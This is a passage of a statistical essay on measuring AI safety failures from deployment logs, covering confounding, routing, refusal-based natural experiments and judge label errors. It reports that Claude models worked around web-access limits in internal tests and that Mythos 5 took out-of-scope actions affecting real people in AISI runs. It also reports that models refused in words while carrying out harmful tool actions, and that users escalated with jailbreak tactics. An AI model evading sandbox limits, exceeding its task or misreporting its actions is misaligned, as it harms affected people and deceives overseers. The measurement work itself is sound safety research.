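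Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It still suspended web access in all its internal tests, Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. While the suspension lasts, new models will have no internal test results with live internet access. An analyst could fill the gap with results from older models, but only by assuming that internet access has the same effect on a more capable model.

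External tests can show how a model behaves under a combination of conditions missing from the logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The model had internet access and ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In nine runs (21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%), it took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. Both conditions applied in all 43 runs, so the runs can't show how much each contributed or whether they interacted. AISI no longer enables internet access as standard in these tests, so similar evidence about later models may be scarce.

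### Gaps inside a combination

A safeguard can also remove only some requests from a combination. In most Claude applications, when cybersecurity safeguards flag a question to Fable 5.2, Anthropic sends it to an older model, Opus 4.8, instead. Flagged biology questions go to Opus 5. An analyst who groups conversations by the model that answered will therefore count the risky requests under the older models.

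Suppose two models are equally safe, each with 4 failures per 10,000 ordinary requests and 24 per 10,000 risky ones. A classifier receives 90,000 ordinary and 10,000 risky requests, and sends 1% of the ordinary ones and 90% of the risky ones to the older model. The newer model answers the rest. It will have about 4 failures per 10,000 requests, and the older model about 22. Weighting by risk would correct this difference unless the classifier sent every request of a certain kind to the older model, because the logs would then have no answers from the newer model to that kind of request.

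This is a harder problem for Yu and Ding's method than a completely empty combination, because the newer model does occur with ordinary accounts, so positivity has to hold within that combination. An analyst can avoid this by defining the condition as the model the user selected and treating the routing as part of the product. But that product has several versions, because API customers have to configure the fallback themselves.

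The routing can also change while the model's name stays the same. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update on 7 August that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Different models could therefore have answered the same biology question sent to "Fable 5" in July and in September.

Releases often change several conditions at once. Fable 5.2 is a new model that writes up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1 and costs 20% less per token. The lower price may attract different customers, so a change in the failure rate after the release would not be the effect of the model alone. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned after US export controls with a new classifier, which blocked the jailbreak that led to those controls in over 99% of cases. Comparing failure rates before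 and after its return would combine the effect of the classifier with any change in who used the model. When two conditions change only once, on the same date, their effects are aliased, meaning that the logs cannot separate them.

### Tools available or tools called

"Tools on" could mean that the operator offered tools, that the user switched them on, or that the model called one. The operator controls only the offer. Whether the model calls a tool depends on the request and, as the experiment by Nawal and colleagues showed, on the language.

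Suppose tools are available to everyone and 10% of requests in each language, English and Swahili, are risky. The model calls a tool for 20% of ordinary requests in either language, but for risky requests it calls one 20% of the time in English and 60% in Swahili. The failure rate depends only on whether the request is risky and whether the model calls a tool. Without a call, it is 4 per 10,000 for ordinary requests and 24 per 10,000 for risky ones. With a call, it is 16 per 10,000 for ordinary requests and 96 per 10,000 for risky ones.

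| Conversations compared | English, failures per 10,000 | Swahili, failures per 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All with tools available | 9.6 | 12.5 |
| Model called a tool | 24.0 | 36.0 |
| Model didn't call a tool | 6.0 | 5.1 |

Swahili adds 2.9 failures per 10,000, all of them through extra tool calls. An analyst who grouped conversations by whether the model made calls would conclude that Swahili adds 12 failures per 10,000 when it does and removes one when it doesn't. This apparent large interaction arises only because a quarter of the Swahili requests with calls are risky, compared with a tenth of the English ones. Adjusting for risk would remove it here, but an analyst couldn't make the equivalent adjustment if the log didn't record the feature of the requests that prompted the calls.

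Defining "tools on" as having tools available also means that some seemingly empty combinations contain data. If the model had tools in conversations with Swahili-speaking consumers but never called them, those conversations still count as "tools on", so that combination isn't empty.

However, operators may not have a reliable record of availability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration connected it to the open internet. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed a set that also had access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged.

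Searching for signs of internet use is a sensible way to find incidents, but it can't count the runs that had access, because a run that never used the internet may leave no such signs. If 10,000 runs had access, 1,000 of them used it and ten of those failed, the failure rate is 10 per 10,000 runs with access but 100 per 10,000 runs that used it. The incidents also show that having access can cover two different conditions, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may act differently from one that knows its connection is real.

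### Account settings and the people behind them

An operator can apply a consumer account's filters, permissions and standing instructions to any conversation, but it can't change who the user is, for example from a company's lawyer to a teenager at home. The result a conversation would have had under a consumer account is therefore well defined if "consumer account" means those settings, but not if it means the person using the account.

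In the invented log, English conversations without tools fail 10 times per 10,000 for businesses and 20 times per 10,000 for consumers. The difference could come from the settings, the people or both. If it comes only from the people, moving a business customer to a consumer account would not change that customer's failure rate. The verification programmes for Mythos create the same problem, because only organisations that have passed a check get the weaker safeguards. The best comparison is probably within a vetted organisation that uses both Fable and Mythos for similar work.

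For its launch decision, the operator can treat Swahili-speaking consumers as a group and ask how tools would change that group's failure rate, without estimating an effect of account type. Conversations with and without tools then have to be comparable only within each group. But the operator still has to predict the effect of tools on this group from their effects on other groups, and weighting the requests can't remove differences between the groups' users.

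### Refusals as a natural experiment

*RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), a study of whether users leave after a model refuses a request, makes the best case for causal estimates from chat logs. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request once and answer it another time. In one sample, ten conversations opened with the same request for an episode of a children's cartoon in which a character hypnotises her cousin. The model refused nine times and complied once, and which users got a refusal was largely a matter of luck.

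Kireyev applied this idea to 15 models in two public collections of conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The treatment $T$ is 1 if the first reply was a refusal, and the outcome $Y$ is 1 if the user sent another message. The quantity of interest is the effect on the conversations that the model did refuse:

$$\tau=E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid T=1].$$

Few requests are exact duplicates, so the analysis also has to adjust for their content, using a risk score for each request and a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its text. One model predicts the chance of a refusal, and others predict whether the user will continue. The method combines the two kinds of prediction so that, in large samples, the estimate is right if either kind is. As a check, Kireyev compared matched pairs of similar requests.

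Some models appear in more than one sample, which gives 19 estimates. Thirteen met the study's standard for precision. In seven of those, users were more likely to disengage after a refusal, by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Adjustment greatly changed the estimates for some models. For Koala-13b, it reduced the raw difference from 21 points to 3, because people who make risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the reply.

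An estimate counted as precise if its 95% interval was no wider than 12 points, but the interval calculation assumed that all conversations were independent. Accounting for users with more than one conversation widened the GPT-3.5-turbo interval to between −5.9 and 22.2 points. The outcome is also the same whether a user gives up or opens a new conversation and tries again.

The same randomness can't help estimate the effects of language, account type or tool access, because all three are fixed before the model generates its first word. It can produce different answers to two identical requests in Swahili, but it doesn't affect whether the operator offered tools.

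The random choices that can determine whether the model calls a tool also shape the rest of its output, which makes it difficult to use them to measure the effect of calls. If the model starts reasoning about how to carry out an attack, for example, it may be more likely both to call a tool and to write something harmful. Kireyev avoids this problem because the outcome is a person's decision after reading the reply.

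Strict safeguards leave little random variation in whether a model refuses. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky requests, and the predicted chance of refusal was above 90% for nearly half of them, so the estimate for this model was too imprecise to include. The study also covers only conversations that began in English.

### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

The usual worry about a deployment log is that users' intent differs between the groups being compared. Two people can type the same question about breaking into a computer system, one to test their own server and the other to attack someone else's. If malicious users are more likely to use tools, the effect of tools estimated from the log will be too large. The error equals the difference in the share of malicious users between the groups, multiplied by how much more often their conversations fail. If malicious users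 account for 3% of conversations with tools and 1% of those without, and their failure rate is higher by 1,000 per 10,000, the error is 20 per 10,000, which is two-thirds of the true effect of 30 for businesses in English.

Nobody can measure this error without knowing who is malicious, but an analyst can calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain a result. Kireyev uses a method developed by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum. Take two matched conversations, one of which ended in a refusal. Without hidden confounding, each was equally likely to be the refused one. Now suppose that a hidden feature could multiply the odds of refusal by up to $\Gamma$. The chance that a particular one of the two was refused could then lie anywhere between

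$$\frac{1}{1+\Gamma}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{\Gamma}{1+\Gamma}.$$

For $\Gamma=3$, this range is 25% to 75%. The analyst raises $\Gamma$ until the result is no longer statistically significant, under the worst-case assumption that the hidden feature also predicts the outcome almost perfectly.

For six of the 13 estimates, $\Gamma$ had to exceed 3, which Kireyev treats as strong evidence. The highest value was 6.3, for the original GPT-4. But two of the six (Koala-13b and GPT-4o-mini on general traffic) showed no clear effect in the main analysis, and their $\Gamma$ values come from pairs matched only on the risk score. In another sample, such matching paired a request for code to "destroy world" with an exam question about a facial nerve. A high $\Gamma$ is not very reassuring when the pairs differ so much in content. Only three of the strong results come from pairs with similar text.

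An operator could apply the same test to tools. Suppose that exactly one conversation failed in each of 50 matched pairs, and in 40 of those pairs it was the one with tools. This result would stop being significant at a $\Gamma$ of about 2.2. In the invented data on English business conversations, the odds of having tools are nine times as high for risky requests as for ordinary ones, so a hidden feature could explain the result even if it were much less strongly related to tool use than the recorded risk is. Kireyev's chance refusals make strong hidden confounding unlikely, at least for near-identical requests, but that reasoning doesn't apply when users choose their own tools.

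### Users who try again

A refusal can also change which combination a person uses next. Someone whose request is refused in English may translate it into Swahili, or move from a work account to a private one. Suppose the log has 1,000 Swahili conversations, 100 of them risky, and 50 more people retry risky requests in Swahili after the model refuses them in English. The share of risky conversations rises from 10% to about 14%. Weighting can correct that share, but people who keep trying may also word their requests more cleverly than others with the same risk score.

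This behaviour violates the assumption that one conversation's result doesn't depend on the combinations under which other conversations ran. It also means that a product rule that looks harmless can change the traffic in other combinations. For example, if Swahili speakers learn that tools work only in English, those who most want tools will write in English.

Kireyev's study has no data on people switching language or account, but it does show that some users persist after a refusal. In the GPT-3.5-turbo sample, 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the request. Jailbreak tactics appeared in 17.3% of them, compared with 4.6% after the model complied. For GPT-4o, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 7.6 percentage points in general traffic but by only 2.9 in a sample chosen for risky requests.

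An operator can reduce the problem by linking conversations from the same user and keeping only the first attempt at each request. This works when someone changes language within one account. It usually won't work when someone changes accounts, because nothing in the log connects the two accounts.

### Product events that could serve instead

An analyst who needs useful variation in language, account type or tool access has to look for events that changed one of these conditions for reasons unrelated to the requests, such as an outage. If tools fail for a day, the operator can compare that day's conversations with those from the days around it. For businesses using Swahili, where the invented rates are 90 with tools and 30 without, about 1,500 conversations during the outage would usually be enough to detect the difference. The comparison fails if people with difficult tasks wait until the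 tools return. An outage also can't fill the empty combination, because it can only remove tools from groups that already have them.

An analyst could also use changes in routing. The August update to Fable 5 sent it some biology questions that would previously have gone to another model. An analyst could compare the change in failures on biology questions with the change in failures on cybersecurity questions over the same weeks, as long as the cybersecurity routing stayed the same. Fable 5's return after the export controls is less suitable because the new classifier was introduced at the same time. The start of that interruption might be more suitable, if nothing else about the product changed then.

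Staged rollouts are better still when the operator chooses the order at random, since this amounts to an experiment. If the largest customers or those who asked first get tools earliest, the early and late groups differ from the start. Operators should therefore record how they chose the order as well as when each account gained access.

A regional launch can provide data on a missing combination. Suppose an operator gives Swahili-speaking consumers tools in Kenya a month before Tanzania. The failure rate rises from 45 to 130 per 10,000 in Kenya and from 45 to 55 in Tanzania. Subtracting Tanzania's increase of 10 from Kenya's increase of 85 gives an effect of 75 per 10,000. This assumes the two countries' failure rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which the operator can partly check by comparing their trends before the launch. It also assumes Tanzanians didn't get early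 access by changing the country on their accounts.

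## Rare failures and labels that err differently by condition

Comparable traffic can still give a poor estimate. Failures are rare, so a combination of conditions with few conversations may contain only a handful of failures. Operators also rely on classifiers or language models to find failures, because there are too many conversations for people to read, and these tools may make more mistakes under some conditions than others.

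### Few failures in a small combination

Suppose the invented log has only 1,000 conversations with Swahili-speaking consumers without tools. At a rate of 45 per 10,000, the operator would expect 4.5 failures. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0045\times0.9955}{1{,}000}}\approx0.0021,$$

or 21 per 10,000, which is nearly half the rate itself. The usual symmetric interval is also unreliable with so few failures. If the log contained four, that interval would run from 1 to 79 per 10,000, while an exact one would run from 11 to 102.

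The estimate for the missing combination is even less precise. It is 115, the sum of four rates minus three others, so its variance is the sum of all seven variances. If each of the other six combinations has 100,000 conversations, the small one still accounts for 95% of that variance. The standard error is about 22, so the 95% interval runs from 72 to 158 even if there is no three-way interaction. Doubling the traffic in the small combination would reduce the standard error to 16, but doubling it in the six large ones would hardly change it.

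The main effect of tools doesn't have this problem. Its formula doesn't use the small combination, so its standard error is only about 2. An operator could therefore have a narrow interval around the main effect of 50 and still know little about the rate for the group it wants to launch to.

### Effective sample size

Uneven balancing weights reduce precision further. The effective sample size, a measure from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, is

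$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted conversations that would give the same precision, provided that every outcome is equally noisy. In the invented data on English business conversations, the 100,000 without tools have weights of 0.78 for ordinary requests and 3 for risky ones, which gives an effective sample size of about 69,000. But the risky requests fail six times as often, so their outcomes are noisier. The estimate is therefore only as precise as one from about 42,000 equally weighted conversations.

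The loss can be much worse when a combination has few requests. If ten of 1,000 requests were risky, each of the ten would need a weight of 30 to raise their share to 30%, and the effective sample size would be only 105.

Kireyev required at least 500 refusals, with an effective sample size of at least 100, before treating an estimate as precise. Those minimums can work when the outcome is whether a user sends another message. But at a rate of 45 failures per 10,000 conversations, a group of 100 would contain no failures about 64% of the time.

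An operator should look at the number of failures as well as the effective sample size. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Pinterest uses a risk score to choose which items to label. In a simulation, making the score much less accurate left the effective sample size roughly the same but widened the confidence intervals by 63%, because the sample contained fewer violations.

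### How a judge can create an interaction

More traffic makes estimates more precise, but it doesn't correct wrong labels. Let $\theta_{tl}$ be the true failure rate with tool setting $t$ (1 for on, 0 for off) in language $l$. The judge's sensitivity $r_l$ is the share of true failures that it flags, and its false-positive rate $f_l$ is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. The rate in the log is then

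$$m_{tl}=r_l\,\theta_{tl}+f_l(1-\theta_{tl})=f_l+(r_l-f_l)\,\theta_{tl},$$

and the apparent effect of tools is

$$m_{1l}-m_{0l}=(r_l-f_l)(\theta_{1l}-\theta_{0l}).$$

The judge shrinks the effect of tools by a factor that depends on the language. If tools really add the same amount $D$ in English ($E$) and Swahili ($S$), the log will show an interaction of

$$\frac{D}{2}\left[(r_S-f_S)-(r_E-f_E)\right]$$

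although the true interaction is zero.

For example, suppose the true failure rates are the same in English and Swahili. The judge catches 95% of failures in English and 70% in Swahili, and it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations in English and 0.5% in Swahili.

| Failures per 10,000 | True rate, both languages | Judged rate, English | Judged rate, Swahili |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tools off | 20 | 29 | 64 |
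| Tools on | 60 | 67 | 92 |
| Effect of tools | 40 | 38 | 28 |

The log shows an interaction of −5, and Swahili appears to add about 30 failures per 10,000 although it actually adds none. The distortion is greater for ratios. Tools triple the true failure rate in both languages, but they appear to multiply it by 2.3 in English and only 1.4 in Swahili. With the seven rates in the invented log, the same judge would raise the estimate for the missing combination from 115 to about 132.

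False positives cause most of the error because harmless conversations far outnumber harmful ones. Of the 64 flagged conversations per 10,000 in Swahili without tools, 50 are harmless. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when one item in 1,000 breaks the rules, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of detections false. Pinterest therefore designs its judge's instructions mainly to reduce false positives, while keeping sensitivity above a minimum.

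The false-positive rate may also depend on tools and language together. For instance, a transcript with tools can quote a harmful web page, and the judge may be worse at distinguishing the quotation from the model's answer in Swahili. If this raised the false-positive rate for Swahili with tools from 0.5% to 1%, tools would appear to add twice as much in Swahili as in English. The false interaction would be about 20, larger than the true interaction of 15 among business accounts in the invented log. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) cites an audit against 6,642 human-verified labels, in which safety judges became substantially less reliable when several features of the data changed at once.

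### Agreement between judges and people

Published checks show that agreement varies by language, though not always in the expected order. *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of safety in African languages, had three reviewers check 150 labels each. The table compares its checks with those from three studies whose main results appeared earlier.

| Study | Human check | Agreement with the judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
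| Nawal and colleagues | 400 answers per language, one native speaker each | English 85%, Chinese 81%, Hindi 78% |
| Vij and colleagues | Chatbot answers in ten languages | Japanese 81%, Telugu 85%, Mandarin 89%, Farsi 91%, French 92%, Korean 93%, at least 95% in the other four |
| Bonás and colleagues | 83 answers in Portuguese, one of the researchers | 89% |
| *AfriGuard* | 150 labels per reviewer | More than 87% |

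The rows aren't directly comparable. For example, Nawal and colleagues counted exact matches on a five-point scale. An operator also can't infer a judge's accuracy from the amount of text available in a language. In the test by Vij and colleagues, Swahili was one of the four languages with at least 95% agreement, while Japanese, which has far more text on the web, did worst. By contrast, *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that judges choosing between two answers did best in European languages and worst in African ones, including Swahili.

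Agreement is also the wrong measure for rare failures. If 45 in 10,000 conversations contain a failure, a judge that never flags anything would agree with people on 99.55% of conversations. The operator needs the sensitivity and the false-positive rate separately. A test set in which half the answers are harmful provides little information about false positives in ordinary traffic.

The direction of the errors also matters. Vij and colleagues found that the most common disagreement involved answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. The judge often accepted these answers, which lowered its sensitivity. Bonás and colleagues found more errors in the other direction. Their judge caught 38 of the 40 actions that the human reviewer considered harmful, but it also flagged seven that the reviewer did not. The judge labeled 95% of all substantive tool calls harmful. After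 reweighting the reviewed sample to match all of these calls, Bonás and colleagues estimated that 83% were harmful (95% interval, 69% to 93%). This estimate assumes that errors in Portuguese are typical of all five languages, because no human checked the labels in Hindi or Mandarin.

Nawal and colleagues had no native speakers to check harm labels in Swahili, Igbo, Lao or Haitian Creole, so they translated some answers into English and had the same judge label them again. Among 148 answers to Swahili requests, 18 changed from harmless to harmful and seven changed the other way. This suggests that the judge had missed some harm in Swahili, although the translation could also have changed the answers. But a second judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read answers in the original languages and labelled fewer of them harmful than the first judge had. These checks show that the labels are unstable, but not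 which judge is right.

### What a harmless label can hide

A correct "harmless" label doesn't mean that a safeguard worked. Nawal and colleagues used another model to audit 200 answers that their judge had labelled harmless. The answers came from four small models that had received harmful requests in English and had to reply in Chinese or Hindi. The auditing model classed only 40.0% as genuine refusals. It classed another 51.5% as deflections, in which the model blamed language difficulties, or failed answers, such as incoherent or irrelevant text. It classed the remaining 8.5% as at least partly harmful, so the judge may have missed some failures.

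The 51.5% figure includes vague answers, which may be deliberate attempts to withhold help. Without them, it falls to 34.5%. In Igbo and Swahili, deflections and failed answers made up 79.2%, or 62.5% without the vague ones. For the closed-weight models, by contrast, refusals made up 77% to 91% of harmless answers in each of the four languages. No human checked the audit's categories.

It makes sense for operators to record refusals and failed answers separately, because a more capable model may fail less often. Harmless tasks can help tell the two apart. Bonás and colleagues paired 11 harmful requests with legitimate tasks that needed the same tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 110 legitimate runs and took no harmful actions when given the matching harmful requests, so its safety on those tasks wasn't due to being unable to use the tools.

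### What counts as a failure with tools

When a model has tools, a failure can be a harmful action as well as harmful text, and the text may give no sign of the action. Bonás and colleagues' judge labeled 8.57% of the 16,822 runs with substantive tool calls as cases where the model refused or objected in words while carrying out the harmful request. For Llama 4 Scout, this was true of 137 of the 231 runs with harmful actions, so a judge that read only the text could miss most of that model's harmful actions.

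This would also distort comparisons between languages. The share of substantive tool calls that contradicted the model's words ranged from 3.19% in Spanish to 16.14% in Mandarin. A text-only judge would therefore tend to miss more harmful actions in Mandarin, but only when tools were on, which would create a false interaction between tools and language in the log. Counting every tool call as harmful would overcount harmful actions, because some calls are defensive, such as reporting the request to a compliance department.

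The operator also has to decide whether an attempted action counts as a failure if it doesn't succeed. Bonás and colleagues replayed the stored calls on a simulated company and found that 74% changed something there. In the invented log, tools add 40 failures per 10,000 for English-speaking consumers and 30 for English-speaking businesses. Suppose all of these are attempted actions, and that every attempt succeeds for businesses but only three-quarters succeed for consumers, whose accounts have fewer permissions. Counting only completed actions would reduce the consumer figure to 30, and the interaction between tools and account type would disappear.

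An operator can reasonably count either attempted or completed actions as failures. Attempts reflect the model's behavior, while completed actions also depend on the product's permissions and filters. The operator should use the same definition in every combination of conditions and could report results for both.

### Correcting the labels

The most direct remedy is to have people label a random sample of conversations from each combination. If a combination has only 1,000 conversations, they can label all of them, which removes the judge's errors but leaves the standard error of 21. For larger combinations, the operator can combine a few human labels with many from the judge.

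One method reverses the formula for the judge's errors. If human labels provide estimates of the sensitivity and false-positive rate, the corrected rate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat m-\hat f}{\hat r-\hat f}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from medical screening. Another method, prediction-powered inference, takes the judge's average over $n$ conversations and subtracts its average error on $m$ others that people have also labelled:

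$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat Y_i-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j-Y_j)$$

Here $\hat Y$ is the judge's label and $Y$ is the human label. A tuned version gives the judge's labels less weight when they are less informative.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each method. The next table applies its formulas to a Swahili combination with a true rate of 45 per 10,000. It assumes the judge from the invented example, 100,000 judge labels and 1,000 human labels.

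| Method | Standard error per 10,000 |
| --- | --- |
| Human labels alone | 21 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 35 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 25 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 18 |

Two of the three corrections do worse than ignoring the judge. The judge raises more false alarms than there are true failures, and 1,000 human labels aren't enough to measure its false-positive rate well. Even the tuned method would need about 14,000 human labels to bring the standard error down to 5, compared with 18,000 without the judge. An operator would have to repeat this labeling for every large combination of conditions.

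Chen and colleagues favour prediction-powered methods because they are more precise. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, prefer the Rogan–Gladen estimator because it still works when failures are more common in the human-labelled sample than in the target traffic. It requires only that the judge have the same sensitivity and false-positive rate in both. The estimator is therefore useful if the operator has a test set with plenty of harmful examples, but error rates measured in English would not correct the labels in Swahili, where the judge may err differently.

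Careful sampling can produce more precise estimates from the same number of human labels. Pinterest selects items with higher risk scores more often, then weights each item by the inverse of its selection probability so that the estimate still represents all views. In a simulation with a violation rate of 0.5% and 10,000 labels, moderate use of the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Relying too heavily on the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with moderate use, because a few items got very large weights. An operator could use the same approach within each combination of conditions. A risk score that worked poorly in Swahili would then make the estimate less precise but wouldn't bias it.

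The conversations that people check should also reflect the weights used in the final analysis. In the earlier example, a false alarm on a risky request without tools counts three times, so an error rate averaged over conversations without those weights could give the wrong correction.

Human labelers also tend to miss more positive cases when such cases are rare, according to *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026). *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that errors in the human labels carry over into estimates of the judge's accuracy. Analysts can correct for known human error rates if the human and the judge err independently, but an ambiguous answer may well lead both to err.

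Pooling data takes less work. Combining four months of traffic would increase the sample from 1,000 conversations to 4,000 and halve the standard error, as long as neither the product nor its users changed. An operator could also assume that the judge has the same error rates for business and consumer accounts in Swahili, and use human labels from both to estimate them. Pooling error rates across languages, however, would leave the false interaction in place here.

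### Labels in the empty combination

Correcting for label errors can't provide a failure rate for the empty combination. It has no conversations for people to label, so they can't measure the judge's sensitivity or false-positive rate there. Even if the operator knew both, the log would contain no judged failure rate to correct. Better labels in the other seven combinations would improve the estimate of 115, but only if there is no three-way interaction.

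The judge's errors would matter again once the operator ran the combination. Suppose the true rate were 115, and the judge caught 70% of failures but wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations. The measured rate would be about 179. An operator who compared that figure with the prediction of 115 would infer a three-way interaction of 16 that doesn't exist. People therefore need to label a sample of the replayed or newly launched conversations before the operator makes that comparison.
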